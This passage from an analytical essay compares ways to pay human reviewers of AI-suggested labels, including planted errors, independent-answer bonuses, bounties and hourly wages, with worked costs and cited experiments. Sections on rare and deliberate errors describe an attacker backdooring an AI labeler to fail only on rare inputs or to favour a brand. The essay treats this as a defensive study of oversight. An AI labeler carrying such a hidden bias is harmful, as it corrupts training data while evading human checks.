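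TrueBit also requires participants to put down deposits, which they lose if they cheat. The deposits make it possible to collect large penalties, but few annotators could leave $200 with a vendor before starting work. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposed dropping the random errors and jackpots. Instead, several participants each submit an answer, and a disagreement triggers a check.

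Airports have used planted errors to test baggage screeners for years. The US Transportation Security Administration's *Threat Image Projection* describes software that projected images of guns and explosives onto X-rays of passengers' bags to keep officers attentive and evaluate them individually. The United Kingdom regulates a similar system for cabin baggage, according to QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*. QinetiQ, which supplies the images, says they improve motivation and vigilance.

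These programs show that an employer can insert planted errors into routine work on a large scale, but they mainly measure performance. The link to pay was loose even at San Francisco's airport, where private security officers competed every spring for prizes of up to $1,500. The contests included finding illegal items in carry-on bags, according to a news report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Incentives vs. the TSA* (2010). An annual prize gives officers a reason to practice, but much less reason to check each bag carefully the rest of the year.

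The closest evidence from labeling comes from a task in which crowdworkers drew boxes around objects. *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* compared several standard ways of improving quality and found that the only one that worked was visible gold items, which told workers how accurate they were. These workers knew when they had been tested, and the improvement may have come from the feedback. A vendor that keeps its planted errors secret until payday would lose that benefit.

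### Tests on simulated annotators

Yin and colleagues tested their scheme on real datasets but simulated the annotators. In one test, they estimated the share of Americans who approved of messages from Joe Biden and Donald Trump after the 2020 election. A model predicted each survey respondent's answer, and simulated annotators corrected some of the predictions within a fixed budget. They then measured how precise the estimate was.

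Their method cost about 80% less than the alternatives to reach the same precision. In a second test, on whether a chemical change in proteins tends to occur in regions without a fixed structure, it cost about 70% less. Part of the method is choosing which items are most worth labeling, but it also beat an alternative that does this.

The simulated annotators responded to bonuses exactly as the model predicts. The method still did better when the researchers made them less responsive, so that they put in only a quarter to three-quarters of the predicted effort. This suggests that a client doesn't need to know precisely how reviewers value money and effort. But a simulation can't show that real reviewers would check every label for the chance of a $2 bonus on one in 20 of them.

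### Making planted errors hard to recognize

Reviewers who can recognize planted errors will correct them, collect the bonuses and approve the rest. Yin and colleagues show that a reviewer's effort on an ordinary item then depends on how likely the reviewer thinks it is that the item is planted. In their example, the bonus is 10, and a reviewer who puts that chance at 5% makes an effort of 0.5. If planted errors are easy enough to recognize that the reviewer puts the chance at 1% for ordinary items, effort on those items falls to 0.1. The reviewer would then miss nine in ten real errors, while the vendor would see a high catch rate on the planted ones.

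Reusing mistakes that the AI made and people corrected is one way to make planted errors realistic. Reviewers can't tell from the label that the error was planted, because the AI really did produce it. But the stock contains only mistakes that somebody noticed. If the AI made equal numbers of typing mistakes and errors that broke the task's rules, and people caught them at the rates Beck and colleagues measured, typing mistakes would make up 73% of the stock. Reviewers would then earn most of their bonuses for errors they were already good at finding.

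Altering correct labels gives the client more control, but convincing errors are hard to make. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers by inserting 100 errors into ten psychology papers, using a list of 62 error types. The AI models found the first set so easily that the test was useless. To make convincing errors, the researchers had to delete text as well as insert mistakes. A vendor could delete one object's mask from a photograph of several objects, since reviewers easily overlook omissions.

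Subtle errors bring the opposite risk, that the altered label is still acceptable. *Tampered ML* (2026) planted flaws in the designs of machine-learning experiments and had people validate the flaws. They saw the original and altered designs side by side and chose the sounder one. They then learned what the flaw was and judged whether it was valid, ambiguous or invalid. A vendor that skips validation may deny a bonus to a reviewer who was right to approve the label. Validating each planted error properly takes the time of at least one other skilled person.

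Planted errors don't have to match real ones in every respect. Yin and colleagues give the example of proofreading, where reading the text is most of the work and mistakes are usually quick to correct. A planted mistake that is unusually easy to correct still gives a proofreader a reason to read, as long as it is no easier to spot than a real one. For the chatbot answers about cooked rice, a planted error would have to be one that the reviewer could find only by looking up the storage time, unlike an obvious spelling mistake.

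### Wrong labels, lost time and flipped answers

A planted error that a reviewer misses stays in the dataset as a wrong label unless the vendor removes it. Suppose a vendor plants 500 errors in a batch of 10,000 items, the AI gets 4% of the rest wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of all the errors. They will miss 76 real errors and 100 planted ones. The vendor knows the right answers to the planted items, so it can restore the correct labels or drop the items, but it has to keep reliable records. Yin and colleagues drop the planted items in their simulations and give the remaining items more weight to compensate.

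The vendor also has to leave planted items out of its statistics. If 5% of the work contained planted errors and the AI's true error rate were 0.4%, a client that counted every correction would conclude that the AI was wrong more than 5% of the time.

Planted errors take reviewers time to correct. In the example with a 15-second handling-time target, a reviewer could fully check about 45% of the items. If the vendor plants errors in 5% of the work and doesn't relax the target, that falls to about 40%. The vendor can avoid some of this drop by telling reviewers that an error was planted as soon as they flag it, which saves them an unnecessary 60-second correction.

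A bonus for planted errors can also reward reviewers who don't read the items. A preference label has only two possible values, so a reviewer who switched every suggested label to the other value would correct every planted error. With the $2.02 bonus and 5 seconds per item, they would earn about $87 an hour while ruining nearly all the data. The model leaves this out because it assumes that reviewers never change a correct label.

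The vendor can prevent this by including as many gold items with correct suggested labels as with wrong ones, and deducting one bonus each time the reviewer flags a correct label. A reviewer who switched every label would then lose as many bonuses as they gained. The vendor only has to withhold bonuses, never collect money from the reviewer.

### Rare and deliberate errors

Someone who tampers with an AI labeler can make it fail only on rare inputs, such as texts that mention a particular company. Suppose these inputs make up one item in 100,000 and the AI makes no other mistakes. With a 2% audit, the fine for a missed error would have to be about $80,000 to make checking worthwhile for reviewers. Ordinary accuracy pay gives reviewers the least reason to check when the AI is almost always right, and a careful attacker would keep the AI accurate on all other inputs.

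An AI that makes ordinary mistakes is safer against this kind of attack, because reviewers who expect an error in one label out of 25 have some reason to read every item, including the ones the attacker has targeted. A client that switches to a more accurate AI gets fewer accidental errors but may lose this protection.

Planted errors can give reviewers a reason to read carefully again, but reviewers will learn to look for the kinds of error that earn the bonus. Suppose an attacker has trained the AI labeler to prefer answers about storing rice that recommend a certain brand of container. If both answers in a pair give a safe storage time, a reviewer who has earned bonuses only for factual mistakes would check the facts and approve the label. Checking the facts more carefully would not reveal the labeler's preference for the brand.

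A collection of the AI's past mistakes won't contain this kind of error if nobody has caught one. The client then has to guess what errors an attacker might want and plant examples of them, such as unexplained preferences for a brand or a political party. It also has to hide the examples from anyone who could tamper with the labeler, since an attacker who knew what they were could choose a different kind of error.

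## Bonuses for independent answers and for confirmed corrections

A vendor that plants errors has to create them and later remove them. Two other designs pay for work on the real items. One gives reviewers a bonus for answering an item themselves instead of accepting the AI's answer, and the other pays a bounty for each real error they correct. One experiment with paid participants has tested the bonus. The evidence for the bounty comes from fields other than labeling, mainly software security.

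### When accepting the AI is the rational choice

Joshua Holstein, Patrick Hemmer, Gerhard Satzger and Wei Sun presented a model of this choice in 2026, in *When Thinking Pays Off*. A person sees an AI's answer and either accepts it or solves the item alone. They gain a reward γ if the final answer is right and lose a penalty β if it is wrong. Solving also costs them effort worth λ, whatever the result. If A is the chance that the AI is right and H is the chance that the person would be right alone, accepting is worth

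Aγ − (1 − A)β,

and solving is worth

Hγ − (1 − H)β − λ.

Accepting is at least as good whenever

A ≥ H − λ/(γ + β).

The sum γ + β is the difference in payoff between a right answer and a wrong one. If working out their own answer took no effort, the person would accept the AI's answer only when the AI was at least as likely to be right as they were. The effort involved lowers that threshold.

Suppose a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and an annotator values the effort of solving a task at 1.5 pence. An annotator with a 70% chance of being right alone should accept any suggestion with at least a 45% chance of being right. They know they would do better than an AI that is right half the time, but the extra accuracy is worth only 1.2 pence to them, which is less than the effort. A penalty of 6 pence for wrong answers would double the difference in pay between right and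 wrong answers and raise the threshold to 57.5%.

Now add a bonus θ that the person receives only for solving the item alone and getting it right. The threshold becomes

A ≥ H + (θH − λ)/(γ + β).

The distortion disappears when θ = λ/H, which is about 2.1 pence in the example. A smaller bonus leaves some over-reliance, and a larger one pays people to overrule an AI that is better than they are. To set the bonus, a vendor would therefore need to know how much effort an item takes and how often its reviewers would label it correctly, and both vary from person to person.

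### The experiment with three pay schemes

Holstein and colleagues tested the idea on 180 US residents recruited through Prolific, 60 for each pay scheme. Participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. Each photograph appeared with the AI's answer and one of four confidence levels. They could accept the answer or choose to solve the item themselves, which opened a grid of the 16 categories and hid the AI's answer.

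The researchers picked the photographs so that the AI was right on half of them. On ten, the AI was right and people working alone were usually wrong. On another ten it was the other way round, and on the remaining ten the AI and people tended to be either both right or both wrong.

Everyone received £1 for taking part and could earn up to £1.80 more. Under ordinary pay, each right answer earned 6 pence. In the second scheme, a right answer earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if the participant had chosen to solve the item. In the third, a right answer also earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if the participant had chosen to solve the item and the AI's confidence was below 50%, as it was for half of the photographs.

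| | Ordinary pay | Bonus on every item | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers accepted | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people outperform the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Items completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses clearly made people accept fewer of the AI's answers, but the averages overstate the drop because the analysis gave the most weight to people who always did the same thing, such as those who never accepted an answer. With a bonus on every item, the average acceptance rate is 13.0%, which is lower than the rate for any of the three groups of photographs it combines. Weighting the three groups equally still gives a large effect, with acceptance rates of about 48% under ordinary pay, 21% with a bonus on every item and 33% with the targeted bonus.

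Much of the drop was also in acceptance of correct answers. Where the AI was right and people usually weren't, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 29.7% with a bonus on every item and to 52.3% with the targeted bonus. Where the AI was wrong, people had accepted only 22.1% of its answers to begin with, and the two bonuses lowered this to 15.4% and 13.1%, respectively.

The evidence on accuracy is much weaker than the paper suggests. Its most encouraging result is a rise from 49.9% to 57.3% where people outperform the AI, which it reports as highly significant. But the difference is a quarter of a standard deviation. With 60 people in each group, a gap at least that large would appear about 17% of the time if the bonus did nothing. The reported test statistic is about seven times what such a gap should produce, perhaps because the calculation treated the weights as extra participants. A new experiment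 would need about 250 people per scheme to have a good chance of detecting an effect of this size, and about 2,000 to detect the one-point gain in overall accuracy.

Participants with the targeted bonus also completed fewer items. They rated the work as more mentally demanding, which may explain part of the slowdown. The difference in speed between the two bonus schemes is statistically significant, but the difference between the targeted bonus and ordinary pay could be chance. Multiplying items completed by accuracy gives about 15.4 right answers in five minutes with the targeted bonus, compared with 16.3 under ordinary pay.

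### Choosing to solve and then copying the AI

The schemes paid the bonus to participants who chose "solve" and answered correctly, even if their answer matched the AI's. A participant could therefore read the AI's answer, click "solve", pick the same category from the grid and get the bonus. One participant wrote that they took the bonus when they were "pretty sure and the AI backed it up".

With a bonus on every item, participants clicked "solve" and then entered the same answer as the AI for 45.4% of answers. Some of these matches were honest agreement, since two good judges will often give the same answer, but the accuracy figures suggest that some were copied. On the photographs that people usually get wrong alone, participants accepted far fewer AI answers with this bonus, yet their accuracy rose from 81.4% to 84.1%. People who were truly working alone should have done much worse. On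 the photographs the AI got wrong, participants accepted fewer of its answers but were no more accurate, as would happen if some of them had clicked "solve" and entered the AI's mistake.

The bonus was probably too generous. The researchers assumed that solving a photograph took 20 seconds and set the bonus so that always accepting and always solving would pay the same. Participants with a bonus on every item averaged 11 seconds per photograph, even though they chose to solve most of them.

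Copying would be a far bigger problem in an ordinary labeling job, where the AI is right much more often. Take the reviewer from the earlier examples, who earns 2 cents an item, and suppose again that 4% of the labels are wrong. A bonus of about 9 cents for each correct independent answer would make checking pay $14.40 an hour, the same as approving everything. But a reviewer who spends one extra second clicking "solve" and then copies the AI would be right 96% of the time and earn about $64 an hour, so the bonus would work just like accuracy pay. To avoid this, the vendor has to hide the suggested label until the reviewer has answered.

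The vendor also has to know which answers are right. In the experiment, every photograph had a known category. A vendor that audits 2% of its items could pay the bonus only on those, and would have to raise it from 9 cents to about $4.50 to keep the expected bonus per item the same.

### Targeting the bonus by confidence

A bonus targeted at items where the AI has low confidence directs effort to those items and reduces copying on them. Participants with the targeted bonus accepted 10.1% of the AI's answers on photographs that carried the bonus and 45.2% on the others.

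The model had predicted a bigger difference. A right answer earned only 3 pence under this scheme, so on photographs without a bonus, the person in the earlier example should have accepted any suggestion with at least a 20% chance of being right. Real participants still solved more than half of those photographs. Some may have distrusted the AI or enjoyed the puzzle.

Targeting works only if the AI's confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The researchers adjusted their AI's confidence scores to calibrate them. They also fixed the cutoff at 50%, which wouldn't suit every job. A preference label, for example, has only two possible values, so a calibrated AI is always at least 50% confident in the one it suggests, and no item would earn the bonus. The vendor would have to set the cutoff at the confidence level below which its reviewers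 do better than the AI, and measure that level again whenever the AI changes.

Even a well-chosen cutoff gives reviewers no reason to look for mistakes in high-confidence labels. A client worried about such mistakes could also offer the bonus on a random sample of these labels, but reviewers would need to believe that some of them were wrong.

### How large a bounty has to be

A bounty pays only when a reviewer corrects a real error and someone confirms the correction, so copying the AI's label earns nothing. Reviewers decide where to look for errors.

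With the same pay and times as before, the reviewer who checks every label gives up $2.24 in earnings for each error found when 4% of labels are wrong, so the bounty has to be at least that much. With w as the pay per item, a as the time to approve unread, T as the average time to check and p as the AI error rate, the break-even bounty is

w(T − a)/(ap).

| | 4% of labels wrong | 0.4% of labels wrong |
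|---|---|---|
| Break-even bounty | $2.24 | $20.24 |
| Average time between bounties | 11 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Average pay per item, including the 2 cents | 11 cents | 10 cents |

The bounty grows about ninefold as errors become ten times rarer, much as a fine would. But the client pays it on a tenth as many items, so the average cost per item hardly changes. This is a big advantage over paying for every correct label, where the client pays the larger reward on nearly every item. The cost of each error removed still rises, as it does with planted errors.

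A reviewer who catches only 80% of the errors needs a larger bounty, about $2.74 at the higher error rate and $25 at the lower one. If the client rejects one valid correction in five, a $2.24 bounty has to rise to $2.80 to be worth the same to the reviewer. If the person confirming the corrections sees the AI's label and sides with it half the time, the bounty has to double.

The client also has to keep adjusting the bounty. If the AI improves from 4% errors to 0.4% and the bounty stays at $2.24, a reviewer who checks everything earns about $4.13 an hour, less than a third of what they could earn by approving labels unread. The number of claims will fall, but the client can't tell from the drop whether the AI has improved or the reviewers have stopped looking. If the client uses the corrections to retrain the AI, good reviewing also reduces the number of bounties reviewers can earn later.

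A bounty is impractical for very rare errors. If an attacker has made the labeler fail on one item in 100,000, and it makes no other mistakes, the bounty would have to be about $8,000. A reviewer would collect it about once every 700 hours, or four months of full-time work.

Some programs avoid such irregular pay by combining a fee with a bonus. ERROR, a project based at the University of Bern, pays people to look for mistakes in published research. Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors* describes a base fee for reviewers plus a bonus, and the University of Bern's *ERROR* states, "The more severe the error, the larger the payout." A vendor could likewise pay more for catching a reversed preference than a slightly misplaced outline. Otherwise, reviewers have an incentive to look for the easy errors first.

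### False flags and the cost of confirming

Someone has to check every claimed correction, because some will be wrong. Suppose a careful reviewer catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 2% of the correct labels. In a batch of 10,000 items with an AI error rate of 4%, they make 320 valid corrections and 192 false flags. If the AI error rate is 0.4%, they make 32 valid corrections and 199 false flags. The share of claims that are valid falls from 63% to 14%, even though the reviewer is just as careful.

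If a second person earning $20 an hour needs two minutes to judge a claim, confirming costs about $1.07 per valid correction at the higher error rate and $4.80 at the lower one. The time needed depends heavily on the item. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in well-known datasets and MTurk workers to judge them. The estimated time was 5 seconds per image, which comes to one cent at $7.20 an hour. Workers chose between the original label and the algorithm's, shown in random order, or answered "both" or "neither". The total cost was $1,623.

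Quick confirmation can also be wrong. One image was labeled "tick", and the algorithm proposed "scorpion". It showed a camel spider, which is neither, and the workers misjudged it. A reviewer who had correctly identified the animal might have lost the bounty because of people who spent five seconds on the image.

When claims are easy to make and slow to check, reviewers can receive many false ones, as happened with security reports for curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. Curl's maintainers began paying for reports of security flaws in 2019. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that the scheme had paid over $90,000 for 81 genuine flaws and that he had considered it a success. By July 2025, however, only about 5% of that year's reports were genuine, and around a fifth were what Stenberg called "AI slop".

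Each report occupied three or four people for at least half an hour, and sometimes for three hours. Since only one report in 20 was genuine, the team spent at least 30 hours of work on each real flaw, in addition to paying the reward. According to LWN, a news site about free software, curl ended the bounty in January 2026 because of the volume of reports.

An annotation vendor would be in a better position than curl because it knows who its reviewers are and chooses which items they see, and because most labels take far less time to judge than a security flaw. But it would face the same basic imbalance if a reviewer could make a claim in one click and a colleague needed two minutes to refute it. At a 4% error rate and a $2.24 bounty, a reviewer who switched every preference label without reading the items would earn about $79 an hour and send the whole batch to the confirmers.

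### Penalties for wrong flags

A small penalty for false flags is enough to stop annotators from flagging everything. At an error rate of 4%, random flags stop being profitable once each false flag costs the annotator about 9 cents. At 0.4%, the figure is about 8 cents, because the larger bounty and the lower chance of winning it nearly cancel out.

Such a small penalty still leaves room for a lot of guessing. If a correct flag earns $2.24 and a wrong one loses 9 cents, a reviewer gains on average by flagging any label with more than a 4% chance of being wrong. If the client wants flags only on labels that are more likely wrong than right, the penalty has to equal the bounty. At an error rate of 4%, the careful reviewer could still come out ahead, though penalties would take back 60% of the bounties. At 0.4%, reviewing the same way would leave the reviewer owing about $3,400 on a batch with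 a basic fee of $200. A reviewer facing that loss would flag only obvious errors and approve the other labels. A vendor can reduce the risk by letting reviewers escalate doubtful labels with no bounty or penalty.

Penalties also have to be hard to avoid. Curl reports went through HackerOne, a platform that lowers people's reputation scores when they submit invalid reports. Stenberg found that this worried experienced users a little, but new ones could open another account the following week. LWN reports that curl also tried a form asking people to declare AI use, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting to it, and public shaming, which helped only somewhat. Stenberg also considered charging a fee, refunded for genuine reports. He expected it to slow people down, but thought it hostile for an open project and a nuisance to run.

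Subtracting penalties from bounties deters only reviewers who have already earned bounties. A new reviewer with no bounties to lose can still flag everything in the first hour, so the vendor would have to cap the number of claims until the reviewer has a track record.

### Collusion and who may claim

Bounties also give a reviewer and a confirmer a reason to pass false corrections together and split the money, and the temptation is much greater at $20 a correction than at $2. Moderators at Cognizant pressured auditors over a single point in an accuracy score, even without a bounty. The vendor can make collusion harder by assigning confirmers at random and having them judge the labels blind, as with appeals.

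Someone who can change the suggested labels could insert errors and tell a friend where they are. Reviewers who see the same items could also tell each other where an error is, and the client would then pay several bonuses for the same correction.

The rules of a 2025 bounty address some of these problems. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, offered money to people who found serious mistakes in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions and answers they had built for testing AI models. Only the first person to report a mistake could be paid, and typos didn't count. The organizers barred their own employees and contractors from taking part, which excluded the people best placed to plant or leak a mistake, along with many of those best placed to find one. A vendor that wants its own reviewers to earn bounties can't copy this ban.

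Those rules gave the organizers sole discretion over what counted as a valid report and did not guarantee payment even for a severe error. This protects the budget, but a reviewer has little reason to spend an hour on an error if the client can accept the correction and refuse to pay. A vendor could reduce this risk by publishing what counts as an error and having someone with no stake in the client's budget decide disputes.

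Of these programs, the exam bounty is also the most similar to checking labels, since people compared a question with its recorded answer. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that the organizers removed all the errors that people had correctly flagged, as well as questions that were easy to look up, and settled on 2,500 questions, down from 3,000. When Scale AI later checked a set of the questions, it still found mistakes in 18% of them. A count of removed errors can make a bounty look successful, but it doesn't show what share of the errors people found.

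### Who collects the bounties

In 2007, the physicist Garrett Lisi offered $100 to anyone who could find sign errors in a set of online physics notes, but nobody tried. FQxI's *I Paid the Clanker* describes how an AI agent claimed the prize in 2026 with six findings. Lisi had by then expanded the notes about tenfold, and he paid even though the errors dated from long after the original contest.

Reviewers could use AI in the same way, and it would probably work well for some kinds of checking. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how well AI models find errors in research papers about public policy. In July 2026, the best model found 99% of the errors in a test with one error per paper, up from around 30% for the best models 18 months earlier. The lowest cost of finding half of the errors had fallen by a factor of about 90 in a year.

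If a second AI can find a wrong label for a few cents, the client has no reason to pay a reviewer $20 for passing on that AI's answer. The client can run the second AI itself and ask people to check the remaining labels. Errors will be rarer among those, so the bounty for each has to be higher, and they will tend to be errors that both models make. To find them, a person has to look at the item independently, which a bounty can't guarantee.

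### Comparing the designs

The costs in this table are for the reviewer who earns 2 cents an item, at AI error rates of 4% and 0.4%. They leave out the cost of running audits, making planted errors and confirming claims.

| What the vendor does | What earns or loses money | Cost as the AI improves | How reviewers can game it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines missed errors | An error found in a 2% audit | Fine rises from $20 to $200 | Quit before paying | Calculations and economic models |
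| Pays for correct labels | Each label that is right | Reward rises from $1.87 to almost $17 per label | Approve everything | Little effect from two accuracy bonuses, more from guaranteed payments |
| Pays for agreement | Matching another reviewer | Rises, because checking adds fewer matches | All approve everything | Theory, mixed experiments and simulated cheaters |
| Plants errors | Correcting a planted error | Steady, at 11 to 12 cents an item | Recognize the planted errors | Simulated annotators |
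| Pays for every independent answer | Solving an item correctly | Steady, at 10 to 11 cents an item, if nobody copies | Click "solve" and copy the AI | 180-person experiment: less reliance, no gain in accuracy |
| Targets that bonus | Solving a low-confidence item correctly | Falls if fewer items qualify | Copy the AI on those items | Same experiment: less reliance, uncertain gain in accuracy |
| Pays bounties | A confirmed correction | Bounty rises from $2.24 to $20, but stays at 10 to 11 cents an item | Flag everything, or collude with the confirmer | Programs in software, research and exam questions |

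A vendor could combine the bounty with planted errors by paying the same amount for each valid correction of a real or planted error. If it plants errors in 5% of the work, the break-even payment is about $1.15 when the AI gets 4% of the other labels wrong and $1.73 when the AI gets 0.4% wrong. The break-even payment varies much less than it would with a bounty alone, and reviewers still get paid for finding real errors. If claims fall, the catch rate on planted errors would also help the client tell whether the AI has improved or reviewers have stopped looking.

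This combination still depends on reviewers being unable to tell planted errors from real ones. At the lower error rate, a reviewer who could recognize the planted errors would expect to earn 0.7 cents from checking any other item, which would take about 8 cents' worth of time.

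## Paying by the hour and changing what approval costs

A bonus for catching errors has to be larger than what reviewers earn by rushing. A vendor could instead stop rewarding speed, either by paying reviewers by the hour or by changing the task so that approving a label without reading it saves little time.

### Why a flat wage can work better than pay for output

The best-known argument for a flat wage comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to students' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Label review is similar in that the vendor can easily count finished items but can't see whether the reviewer checked them properly.

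In the model, workers divide their attention between tasks, and the more attention they give one task, the more of a burden it is to attend to the others. For a fixed wage, they will do a certain amount of work and divide it as the employer wishes, because they have no preference themselves. Once the employer pays for output on one task, they shift their attention to it. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, the best contract is a fixed wage with no incentive.

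In less extreme cases, the best rate of pay for the measured task depends on

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂).

B₁ is what the client gains from a little more reviewer effort on speed, and B₂ is what it gains from a little more effort on checking. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much checking effort the reviewer drops for each extra unit of effort on speed. The best rate of pay for speed is B₁ minus B₂ times this ratio, scaled down for the risk that the reviewer bears. If the ratio is one half and B₂ is more than twice B₁, the result is negative, and the client shouldn't pay for speed.

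The argument for a flat wage assumes that reviewers will do some checking without extra pay and that the vendor can't measure this checking. A vendor that plants errors in the labels can measure part of it, which weakens the argument.

### Windshields, clocks and envelopes

Piece rates can work well if the employer can trace bad work. In *Performance Pay and Productivity*, Lazear (2000) studied Safelite, a US company that switched its windshield installers from hourly wages to pay per windshield. Output per worker rose by 44%. In an earlier version of the study, Lazear (1996) attributed more than half of the gain to the same people producing more, and the rest to Safelite keeping and hiring more productive workers.

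Most badly fitted windshields soon broke, and Safelite knew who had installed them. The installer had to redo the job unpaid and buy the replacement glass before getting any more paid work. A labeling vendor also knows who approved each label, but it usually can't tell when an approved label is wrong, because a bad label doesn't break the way a windshield does.

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, studied factories where managers couldn't trace defects. They offered 126 workers at five Chinese firms a bonus for output and secretly had inspectors check every unit. Among workers on an hourly wage, output rose by 29% and the defect rate by 97%, so they made roughly two and a half times as many defective units an hour. Workers already on piece rates increased their output by only 3.7%, with no significant change in defects.

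A vendor that adds a speed bonus to an hourly wage could therefore lose much of the benefit of paying by the hour. But Hong and colleagues didn't move anyone from piece rates to a flat wage, so their experiment doesn't show that such a move would reduce errors.

In one experiment, workers paid partly by the piece made fewer record-keeping errors than workers paid only by the hour. For *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012) hired 66 temporary workers to pack fundraising letters. Some earned $9 an hour, and others earned $8 an hour plus 20 cents per envelope. Both groups packed 13 or 14 envelopes an hour, but the piece-rate group made 0.20 errors per envelope, compared with 0.49 for the hourly group.

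Al-Ubaydli and colleagues think the workers took the piece rate as a sign that the employer was good at monitoring. Their job lasted only two days, and they couldn't tell how closely anyone would check their work. Reviewers who have spent months with a vendor have a much better idea of what its audits miss. The piece rate also made up only about a quarter of the workers' earnings, so they had less to gain from rushing than a reviewer paid only per item.

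### Higher pay and guaranteed pay

Paying more doesn't reliably improve the quality of crowdwork. Mason and Watts found that higher pay led people to do more work but not better work, apparently because those who earned more also thought their work was worth more. The payment method mattered more than the amount. People who had to finish a bundle of tasks before getting any money did better work for less pay than people on a piece rate.

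Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, got a better result with a task closer to reviewing. They paid 1,000 MTurk workers 50 cents each to proofread an article containing 20 planted typos. Workers who were promised an extra dollar regardless of performance found 1.3 more typos on average. A dollar bonus for finding most of the typos that others had found produced about the same gain.

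Ho and colleagues suggest that workers feared having poor work rejected and tried harder when they had more to lose. When the researchers guaranteed the basic fee to anyone who found at least one typo, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer typos. A guaranteed hourly wage could have the same drawback, because it removes some of the fear of rejection as well as the reward for rushing.

*Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013) is the most direct comparison of pay per item and pay for time. MTurk workers searched charts of stars' brightness for dips that might reveal a planet. The researchers paid them per chart, per unit of time or per dip marked, at about the same overall cost. The pay scheme significantly affected the quality of the work and the time people spent on it, and the researchers concluded that a client can use pay to trade quality for speed. However, the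 workers marked the charts from scratch and did not review suggested labels.

Workers paid for their time can earn money by doing nothing, so Mao and colleagues ended a session after three minutes of inactivity.

### An hourly wage with a time target

Vendors usually set a target to prevent idling, but a strict target can bring back the pressure to rush. Lazear notes that an hourly wage with a minimum output could be called performance pay, because workers must meet the standard to keep their jobs. But hourly workers gain nothing by going faster than the target.

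The table uses the reviewer from the earlier examples, who takes 5 seconds to approve a label without reading it and an average of 27.4 seconds to check it. The wage is $14.40 an hour, the AI gets 4% of labels wrong, and the reviewer uses all the spare time for checking.

| Target per item | Wages for 10,000 items | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | $200 | 400 |
| 15 seconds | $600 | 220 |
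| 20 seconds | $800 | 130 |
| 27.4 seconds | $1,096 | 0 |

Switching to hourly pay changes very little if the vendor keeps a 5-second target. When reviewers have enough time to check each item fully, an item costs about 11 cents, close to the cost with planted errors or bounties. Reviewers earn the same hourly wage whether or not they use that time to check, so the vendor still has to measure the catch rate.

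### Making approval take nearly as long as checking

Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task without paying for it, by making the alternatives less attractive. A vendor could do this by requiring evidence for approvals as well as corrections. To approve the chatbot answer about cooked rice, for example, the reviewer would have to mark the line in a food safety guide that gives the storage time. Reviewers who had already checked the answer would know where that line is, but the rest would have to find it before they could approve.

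Suppose marking the evidence takes 5 seconds after a proper check and 20 seconds without one. Approving a label without checking it then takes 25 seconds instead of 5, and full checking averages 32.4 seconds. At 2 cents an item, a reviewer who skips the check earns $2.88 an hour and one who checks earns $2.22. Skipping the check now pays 1.3 times as much as checking, down from more than five times. Each error caught costs the reviewer 15 cents in lost pay instead of $2.24. However, careful reviewers need 18% more time per item, and the vendor would have to raise the rate to give anyone a decent wage.

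The evidence reviewers give for an approval has to differ from item to item. If they can paste "matches the guidelines" in two seconds, approving items without reading them still earns more than four times as much as checking them. Reviewers could also approve items unread if an AI filled in the evidence for them.

The evidence for this design is mostly indirect. Beck and colleagues found that people rejected fewer suggestions when rejecting took more work, so people may also approve fewer when approving takes more work. But an extra action isn't enough by itself. The students in Berzak and colleagues' study had to delete a mark beside each word they approved, and they still leaned toward the parser's answers.

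Vendors should also avoid treating unchanged labels as a sign of laziness. In *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025), one annotator explained a rejection by saying "because there are no edits at all". Reviewers who expect to be rejected for making no edits will start changing correct labels.

A simpler option is to disable the approve button for a set time. Mao and colleagues made people spend at least 5 seconds on each chart. With a 25-second delay, skipping the check would save a reviewer only 2.4 seconds per item on average. But the reviewer could spend the delay looking at a phone, and the delay would waste time on items that need only a three-second glance.

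### Asking for the reviewer's answer first

If the vendor hides the AI's label until the reviewer has answered, the reviewer can't simply approve it. Someone on per-item pay can still rush, but this will show up in an ordinary quality score. With an AI error rate of 4%, a reviewer who approves every suggested preference scores 96%, while one who can't see the suggestions and picks at random scores about 50%. Twenty gold items would usually be enough to distinguish the guesser from someone who is right 90% of the time, though a reviewer who always picked the longer answer might be harder to spot.

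The AI's label then serves as a second opinion. Suppose the reviewer is right on 90% of preference pairs and the AI on 96%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 10,000 pairs, they would disagree on about 1,320, which another person could settle, and both would be wrong on only 40. The real number of shared errors would probably be higher, because people and models tend to get the same difficult pairs wrong.

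In the alien-medicine experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people under time pressure followed bad advice less often when they gave their own answer first, but they were much slower.

Answering first is usually impractical for masks, because drawing one takes far longer than reviewing one. It suits labels that take a single click, such as preferences.

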